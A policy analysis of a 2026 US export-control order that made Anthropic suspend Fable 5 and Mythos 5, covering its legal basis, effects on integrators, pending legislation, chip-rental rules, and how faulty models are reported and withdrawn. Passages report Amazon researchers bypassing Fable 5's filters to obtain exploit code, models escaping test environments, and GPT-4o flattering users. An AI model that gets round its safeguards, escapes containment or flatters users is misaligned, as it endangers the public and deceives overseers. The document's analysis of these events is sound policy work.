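BIS took the position in three advisory opinions (2009, 2011 and 2014) that a foreign customer who uses cloud software does not receive an export, provided that the company transfers no source code or controlled technology. Companies relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

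The opinions left a gap that companies could legally use. A Chinese company might need a licence to import an advanced American chip but not to rent time on the same chip in another country. Data centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East built businesses on such rentals, as Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put the weights of certain advanced models on the control list. Sending weights abroad resembles an ordinary software export, but the rule did not address people who only send questions to a model. The rule had little effect because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. On 19 November 2026 BIS formally rescinded most of the rule, including the control on weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule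 Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of vetted organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the general public, with filters that blocked many requests about software flaws. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that let the government examine advanced models for up to a month before release. Participation was voluntary for companies, according to KIRO 7's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

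Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud, then found a way past some of Fable 5's filters. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government.

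On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordering it not to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model without a licence. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

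Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationalities in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models kept working. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that AWS, Amazon's cloud unit, said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions". The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was testing.

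### How the order ended

Lutnick relaxed the order two weeks later, in a letter of 26 June that let approved organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. The security experts on the list could use Mythos 5 again, but companies that had built ordinary products on Fable 5 were still waiting.

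Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the method in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the method in over 99% of cases. It also says the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. A company whose coding assistant ran on Fable 5 therefore got back a product that behaved differently from the one it had tested.

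Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days. In his letter he listed three commitments from Anthropic: to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for restoring it and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

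Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July. Anthropic promised only to restore it to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible, so integrators that bought access through those clouds had no firm date to give their customers.

### The government's security case

The government did not publish its evidence, but its case is clear in outline. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If someone could get past Fable 5's filters, that ability would be open to the public. Amazon's report convinced officials that this was about to happen, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. Axios reports that the administration also said Anthropic had not responded seriously to the report.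 Lutnick's letter cited an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

On the day of the order, Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known. It later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit code.

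Anthropic also argued that a small failure of its filters was not a sign of a large one. It had deliberately set them to block many harmless requests along with the dangerous ones, so someone who gets slightly past them reaches the harmless requests first. Anthropic says Amazon's method was a bypass of this kind. It also said that thousands of hours of testing had not produced a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous help. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

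Anthropic's tests are convincing about the particular finding, because barring a Chinese hacker from Fable 5 achieves little if Kimi K2.7 gives the same answer. They are less convincing about later findings, since several models might find an easy flaw even if only one can find the hard ones. Anthropic itself expected that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. The risk was real, but restricting access by nationality was a strange way to address it, since an American criminal could have used the same method and would have kept access under the order as Lutnick wrote it.

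Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) notes speculation that officials were targeting Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. The government's treatment of OpenAI is some evidence against this speculation. On 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to approved customers at the government's request, although Anthropic received an order rather than a request.

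### Two legal grounds

Commerce based the order on two powers. The first comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology.

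The Act's definition of technology is also a problem. It covers information that someone needs to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown observes that Lutnick's letter did not identify any item for which people need Fable 5 or Mythos 5. An article in Lawfare suggests a possible response for the government. Export rules cover software for carrying out cyberattacks, so a model's explanation of how to carry one out might itself be controlled technology. But this argument applies to particular answers, so it supports filtering those answers much better than it supports barring a foreign lawyer from using the model for help with a contract.

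The second power comes from BIS's own regulations. The bureau can inform a company that a particular export needs a licence because the item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Officials send these "is informed" letters privately and fairly often. According to Just Security, the letters usually concern specific customers, such as a Chinese company that wants to buy chipmaking equipment. Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national, including people with no connection to military intelligence or to those countries. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that Lutnick did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports of the models' hacking abilities give the concern some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

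The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic might have relied on the exemption for published software. The government could reply that the public could use Fable 5 but not get a copy of it. The government would then have to explain why letting a foreigner use a model counts as exporting it if letting the public use it doesn't count as publishing it.

Both powers require an export, so the three advisory opinions are relevant here too. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as stretching laws about technology transfers to cover mere use. IAPS, an AI policy research institute, is less sure. Its *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* notes that the letter refers to "sending or taking" a model out of the country, which could mean only the weights. Lutnick's second letter makes this narrow reading hard to accept. He exempted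 approved customers' foreign employees, who would never have received the weights and would hardly have needed an exemption unless he thought using the model counted as an export.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an integrator in San Jose, California, sued the US government on 23 June in the federal court in Washington, asking a judge to cancel the order. It makes drafting and case management software for lawyers, which it had built on Fable 5, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. In its complaint, the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic is not a party to the case.

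Legion argues that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and two other federal laws, and it sought a preliminary injunction to block the order while the case continued (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026)). Lutnick withdrew the order a week later. No ruling or dismissal appears to have become public by early December 2026. A judge may well decide that there is no longer an order to cancel. Legion's best answer is that Lutnick reserved the right to impose another order, which could also end before a court could rule on it.

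The case shows how little protection integrators had. The government negotiated only with Anthropic and gave Anthropic's customers no notice. Spencer Fane points out that many contracts don't provide for an 18-day outage, which is much longer than the brief outages for which a supplier gives a discount but may be too short for the customer to end the contract. The firm advises customers to ask for prompt notice of any government order and for help in moving to another model.

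### Why a narrow order stopped everyone

Lutnick's order applied to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals. All American users therefore lost access to the models, although the order did not apply to most of them.

Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* explains that the order depended on nationality more than location because the deemed export rule also covers access inside the United States. Anthropic could have blocked internet addresses outside the United States fairly quickly, but that would have cut off Americans abroad on business and still given access to a Canadian doctor in Boston.

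Anthropic usually had only an email address and a payment card for its own chat subscribers, and neither proves nationality. It knew even less about people who used its models through other companies' products. If the hospital summariser ran on Fable 5, Anthropic would see one account key, the integrator's, and perhaps a coded number for each doctor. The hospital could find out which doctors were foreign nationals, but it had no contract with Anthropic and no channel for passing on that information. If the integrator bought access from a cloud host, a request for the information would have to go through one more company.

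Anthropic also couldn't have removed only the integrators with foreign users, because it didn't know which ones they were. Legion, for example, is an American company that sells software to lawyers, and its account might not have shown that some of its programmers were in Canada.

Integrators also had trouble finding out whether the order affected them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists places where a company might overlook a call to a controlled model, including internal tools, automated agents and software that switches to a second model when the first one fails. Some products automatically adopt the newest model, so a company could have started using Fable 5 within three days of its release without choosing to.

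The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues in *The Fable Fiasco* that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. This argument fits downloaded weights well, but the provider's servers are a chokepoint for a model behind an API. Anthropic shut off access worldwide in one evening, though it had no way to shut off only the people the government was worried about.

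### What checks on users would require

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, predicted that people would have to prove their citizenship to use Anthropic's models. Strictly, a green card would also do, since the export rules do not treat permanent residents as foreign nationals. For the order to work without a general shutdown, an integrator would have had to do roughly the following:

1. Find every feature that can send a request to the controlled model, including backup routes.
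2. Establish whether each user is a citizen or permanent resident, either by checking documents or by relying on an employer that has checked them.
3. Send other users' requests to an uncontrolled model, or attach a yes-or-no marker to every request so that the provider can do it.
4. Keep records and let the provider or the government inspect them.

Many programmers could do the third step in a day. The second is the expensive one. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the cost, but a rough calculation gives an idea of it. Assume that the summariser has 40,000 doctors, that an identity company charges $2 to check a document, and that each doctor loses ten minutes worth $100 an hour:

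40,000 × $2 = $80,000

40,000 × (10 ÷ 60) × $100 ≈ $667,000

The total is about $750,000, or nearly $19 per doctor, and almost all of it is the doctors' time. A company selling to hospitals might afford this. A shop whose chatbot has a million anonymous visitors a month could not, and most visitors would leave if asked for a passport, so the shop would use a different model.

The form American employers use to check new employees' right to work already records whether they are citizens or permanent residents. The law restricts other uses of the form, so a hospital would generally have to ask staff again. Some foreign doctors would also have reason to complain of discrimination if the hospital gave them a worse tool than their colleagues.

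Even careful checks would leave gaps. An integrator could attach "yes" to every request, and the provider could not easily tell. Doctors share logins, and an automated agent may work overnight with no user present, then produce a report that a team of mixed nationalities reads in the morning. It is unclear whose nationality would count then. A foreign intelligence service could also obtain an American's login more easily than most people could.

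Lutnick's second letter contained the more practical method of approving organisations and letting them vouch for their staff. A provider then has to check only its customer organisations, and it can investigate a few thousand companies far more easily than millions of people. The method resembles the graded access that OpenAI and Anthropic had already set up for security work, except that the government approves the list. It suits a bank that wants Mythos 5 for its own engineers. But the exemption covered the organisations and their employees and did not mention their customers, so it would not clearly have let an approved security company build the model into a product for sale abroad.

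### The Remote Access Security Act

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clear authority over remote use, in January 2026 with support from both parties. The Senate had not yet voted on its version at the end of July, when Freshfields gave the bill a meaningful chance of becoming law, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it would have to be reintroduced.

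The sponsors mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips. Whether the law would also reach AI models depends on which text passes:

| | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| What BIS could control | Anything subject to US export rules | Only items on the control list |
| Kind of service | Any network connection, apparently including finished software | Rented computers only |
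| Whose access | Any foreign person's | That of governments, companies and people under the jurisdiction of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| Could it cover a model behind an API? | Probably | Probably not |

IAPS wants the Senate text to cover managed platforms, on which a customer can train a model without handling the computers directly. It is right that leaving them out creates a gap, since a Chinese company could avoid the control by renting a more convenient service. IAPS does not recommend adding finished software, which would include most embedded models. But if Congress wants BIS to control access to models, IAPS would prefer that Congress write the limits into the law rather than leave officials to stretch unsuitable powers.

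The bill's existence also weakens the June order. Mayer Brown reads it as a sign that BIS needs new authority to control remote access, authority that Lutnick's letter assumed the bureau already had. Courts are often cautious about drawing conclusions from bills that have not passed, so this argument is more supporting than decisive.

BIS could set a clearer control on models even without the bill. Mayer Brown suggests using the bureau's temporary category for newly controlled technology, with published technical limits. The limits would be hard to write because they would have to measure dangerous ability, but every provider could work out whether its next model would be covered before a letter arrived.

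### The November rule on computing power

A Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule on remote access to computing power took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule does not govern access to AI models. It may affect a company in Shanghai that rents many American chips to train its own model, but it does not require a licence for someone in Shanghai to ask Claude a question. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau's announcement, refers to "chips and servers".

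The rule requires a chip exporter to get a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule applies wherever the data centre is, and it also covers chips that a data centre already owns and later wants to pass on for such a use.

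Computing power is significant above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. This measure combines a chip's top speed with the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

This threshold is low compared with the computing power Chinese companies are reportedly renting, which IAPS puts at the equivalent of 670,000 H100s. BIS also adds together the chips in data centres that share work over a network, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by putting 500 chips in each of three linked buildings.

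BIS refused to apply the de minimis rule to covered chips, so a chip stays under control after a foreign company builds it into its own server, even if the chip accounts for little of the server's value. As with encryption, price is a poor guide to what a chip can do.

The rule also requires information that is easier to get than what the June order required. A data centre has to know where its large business customers and their parent companies are headquartered, which it can often find in company records, rather than the nationality of every user. A Chinese company can still try to hide behind a front company, but the data centre has only a limited number of large customers to investigate.

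Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence, until mid-February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS is taking comments until 19 January. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be among the main subjects of those comments.

The same document removed the unused control on model weights. As of early December 2026, the United States therefore has a detailed rule about renting the chips that run AI models but no general rule about who may use the models. To stop foreign nationals from using a model, the government would probably have to send the model's provider another letter.

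## Reporting incidents and withdrawing a model already in use

The US government took two models out of use in June 2026 with a single letter to their provider, but most faults are discovered more slowly. Someone using a product notices a wrong answer, and their report has to reach a company that can act on it.

### How a report gets lost

Suppose a new version of Heron 2, the imaginary model inside the hospital summariser WardNote, confuses units more often than the old version. A patient takes 100 micrograms of a thyroid hormone a day, but WardNote's summary gives the dose as 100 milligrams, a thousand times the actual dose.

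A doctor who spots the wrong number will probably correct it and move on, because the correction takes five seconds and an incident form takes ten minutes. If the doctor misses it and a pharmacist catches it, the hospital may record a prescribing error without mentioning the software.

If the hospital does suspect WardNote, it complains to WardNote's maker. The maker may struggle to tell whether the fault lies in the model, in the instructions the maker wrote for it or in a badly scanned letter, since the model may well give the right dose when an engineer repeats the request. The maker also has little need to find out, because adding a check that compares every dose in the summary with the note would satisfy the hospital. The maker could then close the complaint, but any fault in Heron 2 would remain in every other product built on it.

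A more conscientious maker might try to tell Heron 2's provider, but if the maker buys access from a cloud host, it may have to report the incident through the host's support desk. The provider then hears only that an unnamed hospital received a wrong dose. Under a no-retention agreement, the provider has no copy of the request, and a single complaint looks like a chance error.

Some rough numbers show how much information can disappear. Suppose the error affects one summary in 50,000, and 500 hospitals each produce 2,000 summaries a month:

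500 × 2,000 ÷ 50,000 = 20 errors a month

A single hospital would have about one error every two years, too few to show a pattern. WardNote's maker could see a pattern if it learned of all 20 errors a month. But if doctors report a quarter of the errors and hospitals pass on half of those reports, the maker learns of only two or three a month. If the maker then passes on one in five, the provider learns of one every two months. These rates are invented, but they are plausible given how few chemical suppliers reported uncovered uses up the chain.

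### Who has to report what

The EU AI Act contains two reporting duties. The first covers high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes it as an early warning system for national authorities. This duty will have little effect before December 2027, when the first of the postponed high-risk rules begin to apply. Makers of medical devices will report most incidents under the existing device rules instead.

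The second duty, already in force, requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (the Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The EU's voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises: a first report within 2 to 15 days depending on severity, an update every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

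California and New York define a "critical safety incident" the same way but set different deadlines, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026).

| Duty | Who reports to the authorities | What counts | Deadline | Between integrator and model provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider, usually the integrator; a deployer must alert it and the authorities | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | No duty either way |
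| EU AI Act and code, models with systemic risk | The model provider | The same harms; under the code, also serious security breaches such as stolen weights | 2 to 15 days under the code | The provider must offer integrators a way to report; they need not use it |
| California SB 53 | The frontier developer | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from stolen or altered weights or from loss of control; some deception of the developer by the model | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | No duty either way |
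| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The frontier developer | The same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | No duty either way |

None of these laws requires WardNote's maker to tell Heron 2's provider about the wrong dose. The AI Act does require model providers to keep their documentation for integrators up to date, so the provider might have to add the confusion over units as a known limitation. But the Act sets no deadline for this, and WardNote's maker may not reread the documentation.

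The state laws leave out most harm from embedded models. A wrong dose that killed one patient would not be a critical safety incident, because a catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single event. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. If a criminal used a stolen hospital password to direct the model in an attack on a bank, the criminal would be overseeing the model, so the attack probably wouldn't count however much it cost.

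The deadlines are also less strict than they look, because they depend on what the developer knows. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, and New York's 72 hours start when it has enough facts to reasonably believe that one occurred. If integrators don't tell the developer about an incident, it has nothing to report. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* sets a penalty of up to $1 million for a large developer's first failure to report a known incident, and up to $3 million for later failures.

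New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, recognised part of this problem when she signed the RAISE Act. Her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), included a sentence allowing a developer to describe the limits of its knowledge when reporting on a model that an unrelated company had modified. Legislators left that sentence out of the Act's section on reporting. It would have excused gaps in the developer's knowledge without reducing them.

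Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, through a state online portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. A doctor can therefore report to the state without going through the companies in the supply chain, though few doctors will know that the portal exists or which model they were using. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, concludes that California still has to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

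A contract could fix the weakest step in reporting, from integrator to provider, at lower cost than a new agency could. The provider could require integrators to report serious faults within three days, with the model's version, the time and an example stripped of personal details. In return, it could promise to warn every affected integrator. Providers already use flow-down terms to pass rules down the supply chain, and could add this reporting requirement to their contracts. Some integrators would ignore it, as some ignore usage policies, but they could no longer claim that nobody had asked them to report.

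### From a changed filter to full withdrawal

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is an early account of what a provider can do when a model already in use turns out to be dangerous. The provider can restrict particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove abilities or features, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. It can also combine these measures, for example by keeping the model running for emergency services while moving everyone else back to an older one.

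The table applies the idea to embedded models, with measures listed from mildest to most severe. The speeds are rough estimates for a model that the provider runs itself. A cloud host may add a delay.

| Correction | Speed | Effect on products |
|---|---|---|
| Change a filter | Hours for a simple rule; weeks for a new classifier | Some harmless requests fail |
| Restrict a function, such as web access | Hours | Features that need the function stop; the rest continue |
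| Replace the version | About a day to restore an old one; weeks or more to retrain | Every product on that version may behave differently |
| Suspend one integrator | Minutes | All of that integrator's customers lose the feature |
| Withdraw the model | Hours | Every product without a fallback loses the feature |

The provider cannot apply these corrections to downloaded copies, although it can publish repaired weights and hope that people install them. O'Brien and colleagues exclude models with published weights from their proposals because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable.

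Two events show how long it can take to withdraw or restore a model. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, flatter users absurdly. OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions within about two days of completing the release, then took roughly another day to restore the previous version. In June 2026, Anthropic shut off Fable 5 in an evening but needed more than two weeks to bring it back with a new classifier.

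The best correction depends on the fault. For wrong doses, Heron 2's provider would do better to restore the old version, because a wrong dose looks too much like a right one for any filter to catch reliably. For the person with the stolen password, a filter on hacking requests is a good first step because it hardly affects doctors. Suspending WardNote's maker would stop that person at once but would also take the summariser away from 500 hospitals. Suspension makes more sense when the integrator is the problem, as OpenAI decided FoloToy was.

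*Deployment Corrections* also asks providers to prepare for incidents by setting thresholds for acting, deciding who may order a shutdown outside working hours, and keeping a list of safety-critical customers to warn first. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeats the list of corrections and adds that they depend on continuous logging. Cloud hosting and no-retention agreements limit that logging.

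Providers have since put much of this into practice, for example through graded access and Fable 5's fallback to an older model. Lawmakers have adopted less of it. California requires large frontier developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but it does not require them to be able to shut a model down, which was a requirement in the vetoed SB 1047.

On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations after dozens of incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. Under these recommendations, which are not yet law, companies would have to report more kinds of incident and keep independently checked plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*,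 2026).

### Pinned versions, retirement dates and fallbacks

Integrators can protect themselves from unwanted changes by pinning, which means tying a product to one dated version of a model. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same 50 easy programming problems. The share of answers that a computer could run directly fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code. A person could ignore the marks, but a product that sent the June answers straight to a computer would have failed on most of them, even if the code inside the marks was good.

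Pinning a version also keeps its faults. A provider can often apply a new filter to every version it runs, but a fix made by retraining reaches only products that move to the new version. WardNote's maker might pin the 3 March version to keep its summaries stable and therefore miss a June version that refuses hacking requests more reliably.

Companies using a model must eventually switch to another because providers retire old ones. In its documentation of late 2025, Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. OpenAI set its dates model by model, giving a year's notice for a long-input version of GPT-4 in 2024 and three months' notice for a preview of GPT-4.5 in 2025. Cloud hosts can have their own timetables. Amazon promised at least six months' notice, so a model could remain on its cloud after the provider's own API had stopped offering it. These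 periods apply to planned retirements, and an emergency withdrawal may come with less notice.

Sixty days is enough for a well-prepared integrator. If WardNote's maker repeats its 3,000 test summaries and a clinician takes two minutes to check each one, the checking will take 100 hours. A few clinicians might finish in a fortnight, but the maker would then have to persuade 500 hospitals to accept the result, and some would want to run their own tests. If the maker had fine-tuned the old version, it would usually have to repeat the fine-tuning before testing.

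When a model has to be withdrawn suddenly, the product can fall back on an older version, another company's model, ordinary software or a person. For a summariser, the simplest fallback is a message telling doctors to read the full note, which is slow but safe. A second model keeps the service running, but the product's maker has to test both models after every change to the product, which roughly doubles the testing. The second model should come from a different provider, since an order or technical failure may affect everything one company offers. An older version from the same provider may have the same fault.

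O'Brien and colleagues want providers to write fallbacks into their contracts for safety-critical uses. The AI Act mentions backup plans as one way to make high-risk systems robust but doesn't require them. A separate law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, is stricter and requires EU banks to have exit plans for technology suppliers that support critical functions. A hospital could reasonably ask for such plans too.

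### What car recalls achieve

The car industry has long found and repaired faulty parts that one company makes and many others install. US law also covers the link between supplier and manufacturer, which AI rules leave out. When a faulty part is in several manufacturers' cars, both the part's maker and each carmaker must report the defect to the road safety regulator, NHTSA, within five working days of deciding that it exists.

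Every car has a unique identification number, and carmakers record which parts went into which cars. State registration records supply the current owner's address, even if the car has been resold. The carmaker must write to owners within 60 days of reporting the defect, and repairs are normally free. It then regularly reports to NHTSA how many cars it has repaired.

NHTSA estimated in 2015 that owners never get about a quarter of recalled vehicles repaired. The largest recall involved airbags that could explode and throw metal fragments at the driver. The Japanese company Takata made them, and they were in cars from 19 manufacturers. By the end of 2018, ten years after the first US recall, 16.7 million of the 50 million inflators under recall were still in use.

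| | Car part | Model behind an API | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the maker find the products? | Yes, from identification numbers | It can find the integrators, but often not their customers | No |
| Who receives notice? | The registered owner, by letter | The integrator, by email | Whoever reads the announcement |
| Who has to act? | The owner | The provider alone can withdraw it | Each person with a copy |
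| Share repaired or withdrawn | About three-quarters | Practically all | Unknown |

A provider that runs its own model can therefore withdraw a faulty model from every product in a few hours without asking the owners, which no carmaker can do with a faulty part. The disadvantage is that WardNote stops working straight away, whereas a driver can usually keep using a recalled car until the appointment.

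Downloaded models are harder to recall than cars were before computers, because nobody keeps a register of copies. A bill of materials helps only people who want to remove a faulty model, and someone who downloaded it because its safeguards were weak would not want to.

AI companies also don't publish anything like a completion rate. After a safety fix, a provider could report each week what share of its traffic still goes to the faulty version. It already has this number for the models it runs, and publishing it would show whether products pinned to the faulty version were moving to the fixed one.

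### Does dependence slow withdrawal?

O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would become less willing to withdraw a model as more products came to depend on it. They compared this with two early cases, in which Microsoft removed its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016 and Meta removed its science model Galactica after three days in 2022. Neither had been available long enough for much to depend on it. A provider that withdraws an established model may break its customers' products, lose those customers to a less cautious rival and face claims for breach of contract.

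OpenAI has at least twice kept or restored access to a model after users objected to its withdrawal. In March 2023 it gave users of Codex, a programming model, three days' notice that access would end. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out that about a hundred research papers had relied on Codex, and after complaints OpenAI kept it available to researchers. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but users who were attached to the model objected strongly, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but left it available on the API for the time being. By then, several families had sued the company over suicides they blamed on the model.

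OpenAI had not withdrawn either model for safety reasons, so these cases show that users can get a withdrawal reversed, but not that a provider would give in to them if a model were seriously dangerous. The shutdown of June 2026 seems to show that a model can be withdrawn quickly, since the government acted within hours and Anthropic complied the same evening, but Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. Officials might have hesitated much longer over a model that had been built into hospital and banking software for a year, and they did not shut down Anthropic's older models.

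A provider is sometimes right to hesitate before withdrawing a model. If WardNote makes one dangerous error in 50,000 summaries, and tired doctors writing by hand make more, withdrawing it would harm patients. Withdrawal is easier to justify for a model that helps criminals break into banks, because the hospitals benefit from keeping it while the banks suffer the attacks. A provider that listens only to its customers will tend to leave such a model running too long.

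Exempting essential customers would make a withdrawal easier to order, but attackers could break into the exempt accounts and carry on from there, as in one of the incidents O'Brien and colleagues imagine. A hospital would be high on any list of essential customers, so the person with the stolen password might keep access after everyone else had lost it. The exemption would be safer if it covered only a version of the model without tools or help with code, which is all a summariser needs.

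Providers could also find out before an emergency how much their customers depend on a model. Some software companies switch off an old feature for about an hour, at an announced time, before removing it permanently. An AI provider could do the same with an ageing model version. Products with a working fallback would keep running, and the other integrators would discover that they lacked one during a short, planned outage.
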